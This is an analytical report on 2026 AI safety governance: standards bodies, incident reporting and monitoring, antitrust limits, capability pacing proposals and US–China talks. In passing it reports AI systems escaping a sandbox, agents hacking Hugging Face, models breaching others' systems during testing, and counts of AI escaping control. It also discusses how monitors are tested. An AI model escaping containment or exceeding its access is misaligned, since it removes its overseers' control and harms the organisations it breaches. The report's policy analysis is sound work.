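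Three companies may agree more easily than six, and small numbers probably also helped the nuclear operators agree. But companies outside the body could benefit from the industry's better reputation without following its rules, and could take customers from a member that delays a release.

The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found in June 2026, has a different job. It turns international standards and established frameworks into criteria that an outside assessor can check, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Each of its specifications covers one part of the chain from computing infrastructure to finished applications. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation best known for supporting open-source software, hosts Appia.

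A hospital might buy a medical assistant from a small company that uses OpenAI's model in another firm's data centre. Without common criteria, the hospital might have to investigate all three suppliers itself. With common criteria, an assessor could check the model and the data centre once, and every later customer could reuse the results. Suppliers would then have a commercial reason to follow the specifications, much as phone makers do. The results would be less useful for deciding whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release, because Appia starts from other bodies' standards, which mostly do not set limits for release.

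OpenAI says it takes part in eight other standards efforts, including the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, the Frontier Model Forum and a consortium led by NIST. It is too early to know whether the new authority would use their work or compete with it. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that such organisations do not necessarily solve anything, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create new ones in response to public concern.

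### OpenAI's proposal for counting incidents

OpenAI also wants governments to take part. On 21 September, two days before its chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council, it published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It asked for a mechanism to keep national and international standards compatible, and for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols. It wants the United States to lead, with CAISI working through similar institutes in other countries. According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), the proposal also covers AI systems that improve themselves.

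The incident standards would cover misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues a goal in ways its developers or users did not intend. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, that the standards would apply both to tests before release and to real use. Developers would classify incidents on a shared scale and follow common rules for tracking, reporting and responding to them.

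Agreeing on a scale is mostly a coordination problem, but the number of incidents a developer reports also depends on how hard it looks for them. Suppose two developers' models each cause 100 incidents a year. Developer A monitors all its models' activity and notices 80% of the incidents in it, so it reports 80. Developer B monitors only a quarter of its models' activity and also notices 80% of the incidents in what it monitors, so it reports 20. B looks four times safer, which gives A an incentive to monitor less.

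A reporting standard therefore also needs a monitoring standard. Lehane calls monitoring the most urgent place for industry standards to start, and reports that OpenAI now monitors everything its newest model does, including its written reasoning. But each developer would have to trust that the others were monitoring too, and nobody outside a company can easily check how it monitors models that it uses only internally. Certified auditors could check this if the developers gave them access.

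Lehane also wants a legal duty to warn victims. If a model breaches another organisation's security during development or testing and gains access to its protected systems or data, the developer would have to tell that organisation promptly in writing. This duty would be easier to enforce than a general promise to report problems, because the victim might discover the intrusion itself.

### When a safety standard becomes a cartel

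American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as illegal without considering their benefits. They judge most technical standards more leniently, by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. This approach usually favors a shared safety test, because the test gives customers information and each company can still decide what to sell.

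A standard can still be illegal if competitors use it to keep someone out. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit (the pipe that protects wires in a building) recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict in its favour. Open-source developers would have a similar complaint if the AI authority's founders designed a test that open models failed for reasons unrelated to safety.

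Good intentions are also a weak defence. An American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, ruling that companies may not defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The usual case for a joint slowdown in AI sounds uncomfortably similar, because it holds that competition makes developers careless.

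The legal risk probably rises with how much the companies agree to give up. A common format for incident reports is fairly safe, and so is a voluntary certificate with open criteria. A promise by all three companies not to release a model that fails a test would be riskier, and an agreement to slow down training would be riskier still because it limits what they produce. A developer can always decide alone to hold back a model after seeing the result of a shared test, but in the held-release game, a developer deciding alone does better by releasing. So the agreements that would most restrain a race are also the hardest to defend in court.

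The special antitrust protection for standard-setting that O'Keefe and colleagues mention does not help much here. A 2004 law reduces the damages a standards organisation may have to pay, but it requires open participation, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. It protects only the organisation, not the companies that take part. FINRA is better protected because the Supreme Court held in 1975 that the SEC's close supervision shielded some practices of FINRA's predecessor from antitrust law. By going ahead without a government supervisor, the AI companies also give up their best chance of similar protection.

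### The lawsuit and the request for a waiver

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that subscribers to AI chatbots sued the four companies on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Public statements alone seem like weak evidence, because the subscribers will need facts that point to an actual agreement, and companies are generally free to ask the government for regulation together. Meetings to set up a standards body would be more useful evidence for a future plaintiff, especially if the participants discussed when to release their models.

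Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Each may be right about a different kind of work. The companies can probably agree on test methods and incident reports under existing law, but agreeing on when to stop would be much riskier.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A good argument against a safety exemption is that it could also shelter agreements that mainly protect the leading companies. But guidance offers limited protection, because customers and competitors can still sue even if the Justice Department tells companies that it does not intend to challenge a plan.

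The Defense Production Act may offer a middle way. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits if they follow the agreed terms. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It might also cover an agreement on testing dangerous models, but the companies would again need the government to sponsor it.

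### Should developers write their own rules?

The sharpest criticism has come from Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a competing Canadian AI company. He accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. Cohere would have a commercial reason to complain even about a fair standard, but the same worry is a serious concern in antitrust law.

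Other critics think the developers will be too lenient with themselves. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says developers' expertise should inform the rules, but companies that might gain from weak oversight cannot write them. It adds that developers have gone back on some of their own safety commitments over the past year. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the pragmatic case for Hassabis's proposal to start with a voluntary system, but wanted a precise plan for making it mandatory, with independent audits. The companies' current plan involves government even less than Hassabis's proposal did.

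In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare the body's industry funding with that of the credit-rating agencies, whose reputation suffered in the 2008 financial crisis because the companies they rated were paying them. They also doubt that American allies would accept a body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. Chinese developers presumably have even less reason to accept it. Foreign developers might seek the body's certificate anyway if it became important enough to American customers, but that incentive would not apply to a model that a government builds for its own military.

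OpenAI has answered some of this criticism. Lehane writes that voluntary commitments are no longer enough, and that industry standards would complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them. OpenAI also endorsed two Californian bills on outside assessors and auditors. This is some evidence that it isn't using the authority to avoid regulation, but endorsing a bill is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product, and OpenAI admits that it had previously declined to endorse some of the bills it now supports.

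*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, an article published by Lawfare, makes a more general case for self-regulation. Its summary argues that a body funded by industry can pay market wages, which government testers cannot. Companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, so a formal process that gives outsiders a role might reduce their influence. These are good arguments, but they are for self-regulation under government supervision, which the companies failed to get.

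Nguyen and colleagues suggest ways to make an industry-funded system more trustworthy. They would let industry fund shared testing tools but not the specifications that define "safe", and would have independent organisations do the evaluations. A single agreement would cover several years of funding and access to models, including those used only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

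The developers could accept much of this without a new law. Courts could enforce a contract that guarantees evaluators money and access, and such a contract carries far less antitrust risk than a promise to delay a release. It would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, but evaluators could find out about the danger and, if the contract also let them publish, warn people about it.

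## Shared limits on AI training and the White House accord

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic each published proposals for rules that would make developers slow down. A contract with evaluators cannot do this. Six companies had signed a safety accord with the White House in September, but it does not require anyone to slow down.

### OpenAI's proposal

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want frontier developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that companies should keep building smarter AI but make sure humans stay in control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

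In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) writes that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible first threshold, because most other safeguards are hard to check if nobody can tell what a model is doing. A developer could test its monitoring by planting known misbehaviour in the records of a model's work and counting how much the monitors catch. But planted examples may be easier to spot than misbehaviour a capable model would come up with itself, and someone still has to decide how much the monitors must catch to pass.

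To compare models, OpenAI suggests pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. It comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. For a text of $N$ tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI usually talks about perplexity, which is $e^L$. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about 1.39. If it improves to one half, its perplexity falls to 2 and its loss to about 0.69.

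*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed this measure on 22 November. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures even though they show competitors more clearly where it stands. Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Developers rarely share such data, so this is fairly good evidence that rivals can start agreeing on a measurement without a law. But neither company has had to stop anything because of the numbers.

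### Problems with a limit on loss

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its model much more dangerous. Pachocki's plan would combine loss with other measurements, which might solve this problem, but the developers would then have to agree on those measurements too.

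Developers would also have to calculate loss in the same way. Suppose two models each give a 100-character text a probability of $e^{-30}$, but one divides the text into 25 tokens and the other into 20.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 25 | 20 |
| Loss per token | 30 / 25 = 1.2 | 30 / 20 = 1.5 |
| Loss per character | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A standard that barred developers from training models to a loss per token below 1.3 would stop A and let B carry on. Measuring loss per character fixes this problem. Agreeing on which text to measure it on is harder. OpenAI uses a sample of its own code, which other developers presumably cannot test their models on unless OpenAI shares it.

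The speed of progress is a further difficulty. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's figures for the evaluator METR, found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. If thresholds were 0.05 apart, OpenAI would reach a new one every 27 months at the old rate and about every four months at the current rate. Its safety researchers would have to prove their safeguards seven times as often, or the company would have to wait for them.

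OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to those that did not. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a bit harsh, since a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could hold a developer back if an outsider judged the demonstration. But the proposed limits can move and have no starting point, so they do not restrain anyone yet.

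### Amodei's two essays

Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. To pace the frontier, roughly as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the term, is to control when developers build AI above a given level of capability. Amodei proposed three steps:

- Companies take in "embedded evaluators", outsiders with much the same access as employees.
- Democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together.
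- The United States seeks coordination with China on AI safety, but keeps its export controls.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and has begun working with embedded evaluators. It cannot take the other two steps without governments. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the September essay as a call for a slowdown. However, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

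The second essay outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing. The government could block internal training as well as commercial releases if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Under the speed limit, a developer with a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Amodei wants to prevent models from building their own successors without any human intervention or understanding.

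A waiting period is easier to write into a standard than a limit on capability, because everyone counts days the same way. Someone would still have to decide which models are significantly more capable. The rule would probably also need embedded evaluators to check how a company uses a model internally.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. The company will also adopt a 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

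### How much time one company can buy

Anthropic's six-week delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, according to the median estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

The estimate is so low mainly because Anthropic's research and development continues in the meantime. When the delayed training run starts, it can use whatever the researchers have learned since November. What the company mostly loses is the new model's help with its research. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster. Doing without it for 42 days then costs

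$$42 \times 0.06 \approx 2.5 \text{ days}$$

of progress. The 6% is only an illustration, but it shows how six weeks can shrink to a few days.

Lifland expects much more from waiting periods:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, applied throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and about 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
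| 60- to 90-day wait after every improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

Waiting periods achieve more because they apply to every new model and directly restrict the use of AI to build better AI. All these estimates are very uncertain. The AI Futures Project also wants a much bigger slowdown, starting with a pause in AI research and development, so it has some reason to find voluntary measures inadequate. But it treats the 14-day wait as a meaningful step, which suggests it doesn't dismiss everything Anthropic does.

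The delay could seriously weaken Anthropic's competitive position. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. In return, the rest of the world gets a few extra days to prepare. The delay may well be worth it if the next model is also better aligned and harder to steal. But it does very little to slow the whole field, and it probably wouldn't do much more if every developer copied it while continuing its research.

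### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House's accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The accord had four commitments but no dates. In early December, the companies agreed on deadlines with the government's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

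| Commitment | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team to monitor model safety | Form the team | |
| External auditor | Hire one | |
| Technical safety controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| Independent board committee to review compliance | | Aim to hold a meeting |

Each company sets its own standards. One might require its monitors to check everything its AI agents do and another might require a tenth of that, and both would meet the January deadline. Their auditors could then approve very different levels of safety. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

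Stan describes the pledges as voluntary. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The companies will probably meet most of the deadlines anyway, because they can easily afford to hire an auditor and journalists could easily discover if they hadn't.

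The accord could still be a useful first step. American chemical makers ran Responsible Care for well over a decade before they made outside audits mandatory, while the AI companies are supposed to have auditors within months. Once auditors have seen several companies' controls, they may also be able to say which standards are too weak, if their contracts allow it.

In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, promising that AI will stay under human control. The Ditchley Foundation drafted the principles after a meeting hosted by King Charles. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

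### Whether companies kept earlier promises

Developers have previously promised to halt development and deployment if their safeguards were not good enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found this commitment in all three company policies it compared. The companies could also update these policies as they learned more about the risks.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that stopping would not help anyone if its competitors continued. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

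These exceptions are understandable, but they make each company's promise depend on the others'. Suppose six companies each have a 90% chance of keeping their promise, and all the promises lapse if any one company breaks its own. The chance that the arrangement survives is $0.9^6$, or about 53%.

Companies have a mixed record on easier promises. From 2023, they made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on testing, security and transparency. Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the public behaviour of 16 signatories, which met only about half of the criteria on average. They did worst on protecting model weights, perhaps partly because companies keep good security secret. OpenAI also promised in 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible within a year, and Fortune reported that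 the team never received that much computing power.

On the other hand, developers have sometimes stopped even when it put them at a disadvantage. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. Altman and Brockman also say that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

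Companies do sometimes restrain themselves. OpenAI stopped after a problem with its own model, and Anthropic delayed its training on its own initiative. But no developer is publicly known to have stopped because it had reached a limit agreed with its rivals. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI did in August. That may have been reasonable, since the escaped model was OpenAI's, but it left OpenAI to bear the burden of pausing alone.

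### Can shared limits hold without a law?

Amodei believes that competition can also push companies towards safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks candidates who choose Anthropic over other companies because of one of its safety practices to tell those companies why. He says that after a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Standards could plausibly spread this way without enforcement, because good researchers are scarce and every developer wants them.

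Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but points out that candidates may just be telling Anthropic what it wants to hear. A more serious objection is that Anthropic has more influence when it is ahead, and staying ahead gives its competitors a reason to speed up. Recruitment also seems better suited to spreading the use of embedded evaluators than to spreading long delays. A company can win back a few candidates by copying an inexpensive practice, but it might lose its customers if it gives up months of progress.

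Even routine safeguards can require substantial computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, so a fixed number of chips can do only about 83% as much of that work ($1/1.2$). A competitor that skips the monitoring avoids this loss. Altman and Brockman argue for shared rules because cautious developers would otherwise fall behind.

If all developers paused together, none would fall behind. Alaga and Schuett proposed such a scheme in *Coordinated pausing*. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work, and the other developers are notified and pause related work. They resume only after they have analysed the danger and taken adequate precautions. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor or a law. Companies would be free to withdraw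 under any of these except a law, and agreements to pause together also carry the antitrust risk that the planned standards authority faces.

Secrecy is another weakness. Training runs take place inside the companies, and so far the companies have supplied the loss figures. As in the model of repeated releases, a promise is unlikely to last if rivals have little chance of catching a violation. Embedded evaluators would improve that chance, but only at companies that let them in and allow them to report what they find.

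The companies do not claim that voluntary limits are enough. Lehane wrote for OpenAI that frontier developers "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks", and called for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* is about the difficulty of getting every frontier developer to agree on how to slow down. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks the threat of lawsuits is not enough on its own because it does not give companies the right incentives.

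Lehane wants the requirements to cover only the few well-resourced developers of the most capable models, which would include OpenAI. This is evidence against the suspicion that these companies are asking for a law to burden smaller competitors. They may also feel safe asking for a law because they do not expect Congress to pass a strict one. How they respond to a bill with real penalties will be better evidence of their motives than their essays.

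California's SB 53, passed in 2025, already gives companies' own safety policies some legal force. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still write a weak framework, or change a strict one if it publishes its reasons. The fine is tiny compared with what a company might gain by training or releasing a model early. A legal limit on training would need much larger penalties or, as Amodei suggests, the power to block a training run.

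Even a strict American law would cover only part of the race. Lifland thinks making the risk from superintelligent AI very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects the two countries would have to slow down together.

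## The United States and China

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and talked about exchanging methods for testing models. These are much smaller steps than slowing AI down together, which the two governments are not close to doing. Even these steps require experts from rival countries to work on the same technical questions, some of which are safer to share than others.

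### What a country risks by working with a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four fields of AI safety work. They asked what a country could lose by working on each with a rival, and considered four risks:

- The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
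- It could reveal other secrets, such as weak points in a country's computer networks.
- It could give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| | Makes AI more capable | Helps the rival in particular | Reveals secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification methods** | Mostly unlikely | Often avoidable | Possible, especially with hardware | Possible, through backdoors |
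| **Shared protocols** | Very unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | No direct opening, but countries may push their own interests |
| **Infrastructure** | Possible | Unlikely to go unnoticed | Depends on the type | Possible, through misuse or tampering |
| **Evaluations** | Unlikely, except indirectly | Possible, through prompting techniques | Depends on the subject | Small for shared questions, larger for joint tests |

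They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols suit rivals better than infrastructure or evaluations do.

Verification here means confirming a claim about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a training run used. Confirming the claim doesn't improve anyone's model, and the two sides can limit what an inspector sees. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members could make military flights over each other's territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. Some secrets might still leak, because an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also notice how the building is guarded. A rival could also plant a backdoor in a checking tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, much as cryptographers tested the AES encryption standard.

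Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or standards for protecting model weights, mostly record what both sides already know. Neither side needs access to the other's models to write them.

Evaluations came out as riskier, partly because the techniques that get the best performance from a model in a test can also make it more useful afterwards. A well-known example is telling a model to think step by step, as the American institute did in the first joint test. That technique is public now, but a laboratory that has found a better one may not want to show it to a rival.

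### Is the safest work worth doing?

Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation in each field. This gap is significant: a protocol that only records what both countries already know may be safe because neither learns much from it. Such a protocol could still be valuable if the two countries need a common rule, as they do for incident reports.

Differences within a field may also matter more than differences between fields. A joint test of whether models invent facts is probably safer than a joint inspection of data centres, although the first is evaluation and the second is verification. The paper's discussion supports this, since many of its ratings depend on which example is considered.

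Designing a verification method together is also much easier than using it. Chatham House objects that China cannot let outsiders see its model weights and training processes, but this applies mainly to using a method. A method that confirms a claim without exposing the weights would answer part of the objection, but methods for checking computing power are still at an early stage.

None of the paper's 22 authors gives a Chinese institution as an affiliation, so the ratings mostly reflect how Western researchers see the risks. Two work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Chinese and Western scientists and so has an interest in finding areas for cooperation. A Chinese team might worry more about protocols, since a country that leads in AI can more easily get its practices written into them. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that both states and companies use standards bodies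 to advance their interests. They consider Chinese misuse of the process the exception, and the rejection of WAPI, China's Wi-Fi security standard, suggests that committees can resist it.

There is some precedent for rivals cooperating on technical safety. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union how its basic locks against unauthorised nuclear detonation worked. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Chinese researchers have been the Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers since 2017, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

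### The official talks in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold talks between governments. The United States had not issued a similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

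The first talks in this series took place in New York in September, when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng. They were part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Biden administration had already held talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024.

Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. By the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments had announced a channel for AI incidents and another round of talks in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that their statements are nearly identical, but the American text refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese text to "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The difference is probably harmless,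 but a reader who took the American term literally could think the channel excluded today's models.

Bessent expected that in November the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

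Neither government appears to have announced a separate round of the AI dialogue in November, an exchange of testing methods, or a working incident channel. Officials may have held the talks quietly around the summit. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

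The talks have at least continued despite some serious disputes. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless, and the New York meeting went ahead twelve days later. On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, three days before the leaders met. Keeping these disputes out of the AI talks probably helped. The American trade representative said chip controls were not on the agenda in September, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary.

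### Why an alert needs a definition

An American or Chinese official who receives a report of trouble with an AI model has to decide whether to warn the other country. If the two countries define an incident differently, one may stay silent about something the other considers urgent, and its silence may look like bad faith.

Two events from 2026 show how much depends on the definition. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Huxiu, citing CNN, reports that in the spring an American military analyst used a chatbot that wrongly reported that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces prepared to board the ship until a senior analyst rejected the chatbot's report. The table adds an imaginary third event and applies three possible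 definitions.

| | Someone suffered harm | An AI acted outside its developer's control | It could have led to a clash between the two countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents hack Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Chatbot misidentifies a ship's cargo | No | No | Yes |
| Model escapes a test environment for an hour | No | Yes | Probably not |

The cargo ship case was the most dangerous of the three for relations between the two countries, but a channel based on harm would not have covered it. Nor would a channel based on loss of control, because the chatbot only made a mistake that people believed.

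The definition also needs a scale of severity. Huxiu cites a British count of 306 incidents of AI escaping control in July 2026, or about ten a day. If 3 of these deserved an alert, and officials recognised all 3 but also sent alerts for 5% of the other 303, they would send about 15 false alerts along with the 3 real ones. The people receiving them might soon stop paying attention.

An agreed definition, a severity scale and a list of what each alert must contain would form a technical standard, since both sides could follow it and check whether the other had. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, rules for classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Huxiu reports that the governments have not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security,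 and that China does not want the United States to decide alone. A written scale would reduce this problem because neither side would have to accept the other's judgement in each case.

Even with a perfect definition, a government may prefer to keep quiet. Suppose a crisis would cost it 50, admitting an incident would cost it 1, and an alert would prevent the crisis. If $m$ is the chance that the rival would otherwise notice the incident and mistake it for an attack, the government gains from sending the alert when

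$$50m > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad m > 2\%.$$

A runaway hacking agent that reaches the rival's networks easily meets this condition, but a model that briefly escapes inside its developer's own systems probably doesn't, because the rival is unlikely to hear of it. So the channel should work best for incidents that cross the border. It may reveal little about near misses inside companies, which could be better evidence of how AI is likely to develop.

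A government also cannot report an incident it does not know about. Lim and Kok note that the plan does not involve the private sector, which runs the most capable models. They also describe a poor record with earlier hotlines. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

### China's own safety standards

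China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, does much of the country's work on AI safety standards. In September 2024 it published an AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guide to the risks of AI and ways to reduce them, and it published a second version a year later. The Framework covers ordinary problems such as biased data and leaks of personal information, but also AI that escapes human control, AI-powered cyberattacks, and AI assistance with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

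The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice names four risks that its signatories must assess, and the Chinese Framework includes close counterparts to at least three of them: weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Chinese and European experts could therefore probably agree on a list of severe risks without much trouble.

The tests are less similar. A Chinese national standard on generative AI services, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks, including discrimination, commercial misconduct and content that violates "core socialist values".

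| | China's GB/T 45654 | Safety chapter of the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| **Applies to** | Generative AI services for the public | The most capable general-purpose models |
| **Main concern** | What the service says | Severe, large-scale harm |
| **Test** | At least 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer | Evaluations that the developer chooses and justifies |
| **Limit** | Refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second | The developer defines acceptable risk |

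The Chinese standard has the definite limits that the European Code lacks, and its second set of questions stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. But a 95% refusal rate would be far too low for questions about weapons. If a model answers a dangerous question 5% of the time, someone who asks ten times has about a 40% chance of getting an answer ($1 - 0.95^{10}$).

The two sides could agree on a testing method without sharing the values behind it. They could agree on how many questions to ask, how many attempts to allow and how to score the answers, while each wrote its own questions about politics. They would need common questions only for dangers that both want to prevent, such as biological weapons. Those questions matter most, but they are also the hardest to share because testers most want to keep them secret.

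China also takes part in ISO and IEC work on AI, and in 2024 it adopted ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI, as a national standard. The European Commission rejected that standard for the AI Act, so China is arguably closer than the EU to the international standard in this area.

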